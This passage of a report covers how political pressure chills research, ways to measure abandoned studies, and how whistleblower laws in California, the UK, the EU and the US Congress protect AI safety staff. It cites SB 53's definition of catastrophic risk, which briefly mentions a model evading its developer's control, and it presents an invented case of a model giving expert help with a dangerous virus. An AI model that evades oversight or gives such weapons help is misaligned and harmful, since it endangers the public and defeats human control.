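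About half (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four people changed jobs or careers because of the controversy, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

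Most of the scientists (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought it had hurt their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner explains that scientists felt safe because they had already censored themselves. Asking them only whether they had lost grants would have revealed almost no harm.

The attack also made some people more determined. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But some who said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research were still disguising that research in their applications.

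The study has clear limits. About 14 of the scientists who replied had dropped studies. The share for the whole group would be 9% if none of the 80 scientists who didn't reply had done so, and 58% if all of them had. Kempner asked people to remember decisions from two or three years earlier, had no comparison group, and warns that the study can't prove the controversy caused the changes. The study also covered only scientists established enough to lead an NIH grant, so it missed students and junior colleagues who may have chosen another subject.

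The political attack lasted about six months and failed, but scientists were still describing its effects on their work more than two years later. By then NIH staff were themselves advising applicants to leave out controversial words, so some of the habits no longer depended on the original threat. If researchers who study online harms behave the same way, they will not quickly resume the work they gave up, even though a court order suspended the visa policy in July 2026. But Kempner surveyed the scientists only once, so her results don't show whether the effect was already fading in 2006.

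In the 2026 SciOPS survey, 36% of scientists reported abandoning work, compared with 17% in her survey, even though the SciOPS sample was not limited to people whom politicians had named. By then the government had cancelled thousands of grants, which gave scientists a stronger reason to abandon work. The two surveys used different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

### Better ways to measure the loss

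Surveys can reduce some of these problems. The Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes one that asked respondents how they would have answered six months earlier. Before the end of 2024, about a quarter of them had already answered a question about satisfaction with their PhD, so the team could compare their memories with their earlier answers.

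Another technique protects respondents even if their answers are subpoenaed. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and tells the truth on tails. A single "yes" therefore reveals nothing certain about the person who gave it. But if 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the real rate is about 20%. This method needs a much larger sample than asking directly, which a small field may not be able to supply.

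**Counting words in grant abstracts** doesn't require surveying researchers. An investigator could compare how many NSF abstracts mentioned misinformation before and after April 2025. But the search would miss grants whose applicants deleted the word, a problem Kempner found when she considered the method for sexuality research. If 100 new grants a year mention misinformation, the research then falls to 80 grants, and half of those applicants remove the word, the search finds only 40. The fall would look like 60% when it was really 20%. To catch the missing grants, people would have to read the abstracts or compare them with the papers that the grants later produce. Public abstracts also cover only the projects NSF funded, so an investigator would need the rejected applications too to learn what scientists stopped proposing.

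Comparing groups that faced a threat with groups that did not helps separate the threat's effects from those of other changes at the time. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, by Larson, Goldman and colleagues, used repeated surveys of federal scientists. It found more reports of political interference at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2018 than in earlier years, but no similar rise at two health agencies. If scientists had generally become more willing to complain, reports would probably have risen at all four agencies.

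The Ithaka survey allows a cruder comparison. In states with restrictive laws, 29% of respondents blamed state law for avoiding a topic, compared with 20% of all respondents. If half the respondents worked in those states, about 11% of the rest also blamed state law. Some of them may have moved, or feared a law that had not yet passed, but others may have been expressing general unease. The 18-point difference between the two groups would then be a better estimate of the laws' effect than the 29%.

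**Registers of planned studies** can help identify abandoned research. In medicine, researchers register many clinical trials before they begin, so anyone can look for trials that never reported a result. A similar register for AI safety would show which planned studies disappeared. Because plans fail for many reasons, researchers would need to compare how often studies on sensitive and neutral subjects fail. The register could still miss some abandoned work, since someone too frightened to publish might also never register.

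**Publication rates for completed company studies** would show how much company review distorts what readers see. To measure them, a company would have to log each study when it starts, not just when a paper is finished, and let an outsider classify the results.

### What a comparison could show for AI safety

The visa policy is the best opportunity for such a test because it threatened foreigners who studied certain subjects but not other researchers. An investigator could take four groups of 100 researchers in the United States and count their papers in the year before the policy and in a year after it. The numbers here are invented.

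| Group | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners who study online harms | 200 | 220 | +10% |
| US citizens who study online harms | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Foreigners who make AI more capable | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| US citizens who make AI more capable | 200 | 300 | +50% |

The first row shows that the foreigners published more than before, but the whole field was growing, so this doesn't mean the policy did no harm. Had they kept pace with citizens in the same field, they would have published 300 papers. Some of the shortfall comes from obstacles that affect every foreigner, such as visa fees and delays. The third row suggests that these reduced output by about 10%, which lowers the expected total to 270. The foreigners published 50 fewer papers than that, or about 19%, and this gap is the estimated effect of threatening people over this particular subject.

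The grant cuts should not distort this result much, because they affected both citizens and foreigners in the field. The field's growth is a bigger problem. If most of the new papers were about AI agents, and citizens worked on agents more often, foreigners would fall behind even if they weren't afraid. The investigator would have to compare citizens and foreigners with the same specialism and career stage, and track those who left the country.

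If many citizens also cut back to protect foreign colleagues, as Rebekah Tromble did, the comparison group would shrink too and the method would understate the loss. Any change would also show up late in papers, since work on many that appeared in 2026 began before the policy. It would show up sooner in conference talks.

This design would reveal little about catastrophic risk, where the pressure comes mainly from employers. Counting public warnings by company staff would be a poor substitute, because events can raise that number whether or not people are afraid. The July 2026 letter from AI company staff drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Employees at several companies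 then began urging executives to pause development.

If 100 employees have a serious concern and 20 of them speak out, the public hears 20 warnings. If an accident raises the number of concerned employees to 1,000 and 100 of them speak out, the public hears five times as many warnings, even though the share of them who stay silent has risen from 80% to 90%. To detect that increase in silence, an investigator would need to know how many employees had a concern, and only a trustworthy survey of company staff could establish that.

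## Does the law protect researchers who warn the public?

A company can usually dismiss an employee who reveals its confidential information. Whistleblower laws make an exception for protected disclosures, which are certain reports of wrongdoing or danger. An employee is protected only if the law covers their type of worker, the problem they report, and the person or body they report it to. If the employer retaliates anyway, a court or tribunal can order a remedy, such as compensation.

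The *Right to Warn* letter, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published in 2024, pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. In most places, a company breaks no law by releasing a model sooner than its safety team would like. Many laws also protect a report to a manager or regulator more readily than a warning to the press.

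### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced AI models and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers every industry. Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill.

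| | California: SB 53 | UK: Employment Rights Act | EU: Directive and AI Act | US: proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
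| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Danger to anyone's health or safety; crimes; breaches of legal duties; environmental damage; cover-ups | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
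| Whom they can tell | Managers, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | Employer, lawyer, approved regulators | Employer, public authorities | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Can they tell the press? | Not under SB 53 | Yes, under strict conditions | Yes, under strict conditions | No |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | Compensation without the usual cap | Set by each member state | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
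| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force; government consulting on changes | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending |

SB 53 protects a narrow group. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most safety researchers at the largest companies would probably be protected. Contractors would not be, nor would an engineer who came across a danger while working on a product. That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53.

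SB 53 defines catastrophic risk just as narrowly. The term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Neither a biased hiring tool nor a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations would meet this definition. The law therefore does little to protect researchers who study present harms.

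SB 53 also lets covered employees report some dangers that would otherwise be lawful, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own safety promises may therefore be breaking the law, and these employees can report this even if they cannot show that a catastrophe is likely.

The British list of problems is much broader and includes dangers to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show that someone's safety "is likely to be endangered", and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Because the wording refers to danger rather than injury, a small chance of a large disaster might qualify. Section 43J voids a contract term, such as DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism, to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure.

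The British government's consultation on these rules runs from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027. According to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), one question is whether the existing list covers AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. The list already covers threats to life, but someone worried that a foreign state could steal a model might have more trouble finding a category that fits.

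Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) explains that the EU directive protects a wider group of people than British law does and puts more emphasis on internal reporting channels. But for AI, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, not to dangers in general. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report that a company had skipped this work. It would be harder to object if the company had done the work and released a risky model anyway. Some of the Act's other duties, including those for high-risk systems, have not taken effect.

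An employee in the EU can go public if authorities fail to act in time on an earlier report, or if the employee has good reason to believe the public faces imminent danger. These rights depend on each member state's law, so they give little protection to someone employed in London or San Francisco.

### What Congress might add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", whether or not the danger involves a breach of the law. It would set no minimum number of deaths, and it would protect contractors and former workers. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or to force a whistleblower into private arbitration first. A whistleblower would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days.

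Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI safety laws, but describes the laws' scope and timing as uncertain under divided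 government.

Newer federal bills concentrate on companies' duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two others, on testing models before release and on being able to shut them down. None of the measures described in these sources would protect an employee who reported a danger.

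An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act could have reduced protection. In September, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's backers, said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". But Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

### An invented case: a failed danger test

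Suppose a safety researcher tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The company's published framework requires staff to report such a result to senior leaders before release. The researcher's managers delay the report and release the model first.

California and the UK would both protect the researcher's report to a manager. California's SB 53 would apply because it covers biological weapons, the researcher's job is to assess such risks, and the company seems to have broken its own framework. The company could reply that the model only repeated information available elsewhere, which SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk. The researcher would then do better to rely on the apparent breach of the framework.

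In the UK, the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Tribunals consider how many people the problem affects and how serious it is, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026). A possible epidemic should easily meet the public interest test. The researcher could also show the evidence to a lawyer while seeking legal advice, without meeting the extra conditions for telling a regulator or the press.

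SB 53 would protect a researcher who reported to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company could not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent the report. The researcher's claim to protection would have been weaker before the model's release, because the company might not yet have broken its framework and an unreleased model may not pose a "specific and substantial" danger.

A British researcher generally does not have to report internally first, but must find the right "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has approved to receive disclosures about certain subjects. There are more than 90, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026). BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review* notes that some sectors, such as retail and construction, have no prescribed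 person of their own. A researcher may not know which body is responsible for a chatbot that helps make a virus, though the law allows for a reasonable mistake about a regulator's remit.

The researcher must also reasonably believe that the information and any allegation are "substantially true". The researcher can easily support the statements that the model failed the test and that managers delayed the report. A claim that the model will cause an epidemic is much harder to support, so reporting only the facts would be safer.

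SB 53 does not include outside evaluators in its list of recipients for protected reports, so a researcher who wanted to warn one would depend on the employer's permission. Anthropic has told its staff to share most kinds of information with the evaluator METR, but someone at a company without such a rule could face dismissal. UK law treats a report to an evaluator as one made to the employer if the employer's own procedure authorises it. Otherwise, the researcher would have to meet the same conditions as for a report to a newspaper.

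SB 53 would not protect a researcher who told a newspaper. UK law might, if the researcher reasonably believed the story was substantially true, did not act for personal gain, and going to the press was reasonable in all the circumstances. The researcher would also need to have already told the employer or a regulator, to have reason to fear retaliation for doing so, or to have no responsible regulator to tell and an employer likely to destroy the evidence.

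That last condition would probably decide the case. A tribunal would look at whether the researcher had followed the company's reporting procedure and how the company had responded. Going to the press would look premature if senior leaders had agreed to withdraw the model the next day, but much more reasonable if they had ignored the report for six weeks while people used the model. The researcher's case would be weaker if the newspaper received the prompts that produced the dangerous instructions, because the public could understand the warning without the prompts.

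A British worker can go to the press about an "exceptionally serious" failure without reporting it elsewhere first. But the failure must actually be that serious; it is not enough for the worker to reasonably believe it is. A researcher would have to risk going to the press before knowing whether a tribunal would agree. UK law also would not protect a disclosure that was itself a crime, such as an unlawful leak of official secrets.

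### If the company retaliates

SB 53 makes a lawsuit less frightening for a covered employee by putting part of the burden of proof on the employer. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding on a temporary order must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers could show that protected reports probably contributed to their dismissal, the company would have to produce evidence for its explanation.

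British law treats a dismissal as automatically unfair if the main reason was a protected disclosure. Employees need no minimum length of service, and the usual limit on compensation does not apply, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). A dismissed employee can ask a tribunal to keep their pay going until it decides the case, but must apply within seven days. The government is considering extending that deadline to 14 days.

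### Warnings that managers set aside

Protection from retaliation doesn't make an employer act on a warning. Before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI executives put the launch schedule ahead of two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. The New York Times saw the employees' emails for its report, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees say the company added no security measures in response to their warnings. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and they said the company dismissed their questions or acted on them too slowly.

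OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but acknowledged a "need to move faster". The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its account relies on people inside the company, but the emails are stronger evidence than what people recalled after the attack. They show that managers received a relevant warning, though they do not prove that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

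Staff warnings had more effect in late September, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company was under intense public scrutiny by then, so this is weak evidence that the same warnings would have worked before July.

SB 53 offers a more formal route than an email to an executive. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, and must update them every month on any investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except reports that accuse them personally. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell staff their rights. The Times report does not mention the two OpenAI employees using this channel. If the employees had used it, directors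 should have heard about the problem but could still have sided with the executives.

Outside certain regulated sectors, UK law does not generally require companies to have a whistleblowing policy. The consultation covers whether to require one of private employers with at least 50 staff. The requirement could follow Ireland's version of the EU rules, under which an impartial person handles each report and must reply by set deadlines.

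AIWI found in early 2026 that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had shared some details and promised to publish the rest. OpenAI's policy stated that staff may report to government agencies, but AIWI thought it left unclear whether the people handling complaints were independent enough of executives and the legal and HR departments. The policy also did not rule out OpenAI using legal privilege to keep the results of an investigation out of court.

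### Employers' concerns about leaks and false alarms

Employers worry that wider protection would bring more mistaken accusations. Even a careful researcher may raise a false alarm if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 20% of the safe ones. It would flag nine dangerous models and 18 safe ones, so only a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. A newspaper story about each flagged model would unfairly damage several companies. A regulator could repeat the test before anyone went public.

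The British government is considering whether to drop the "substantially true" test for reports to regulators. Dropping it would help researchers with incomplete evidence, but Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) warns that the change could encourage speculative claims and burden regulators. Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) reports that the government also acknowledges risks in lowering the threshold. Reports to regulators are less dangerous to employers than disclosures to the press, because a regulator can investigate before it publishes anything.

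A true report can also reveal a trade secret or a method of attack. SB 53 therefore exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Before passing a report to other officials, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. These rules address companies' fears about reports to the Attorney General well, but a protected warning may never reach the public. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without identifying the employees. Readers will learn something about the kinds of danger employees report, but probably not enough to judge a particular model.

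### Results so far

No AI safety researcher is publicly known to have won a retaliation case under SB 53 or the UK Act. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and some disputes may have ended in confidential settlements.

The whistleblower complaints that have become public produced little. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally stopped staff from warning officials. Five senators wrote to OpenAI, but AIWI knows of no disclosed action by the regulator. In Britain, IBTimes UK reports that Andreas Kirsch said he raised DeepMind's ban on criticism in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. Google relaxed its terms only after he and Sofia Liguori resigned and spoke publicly.
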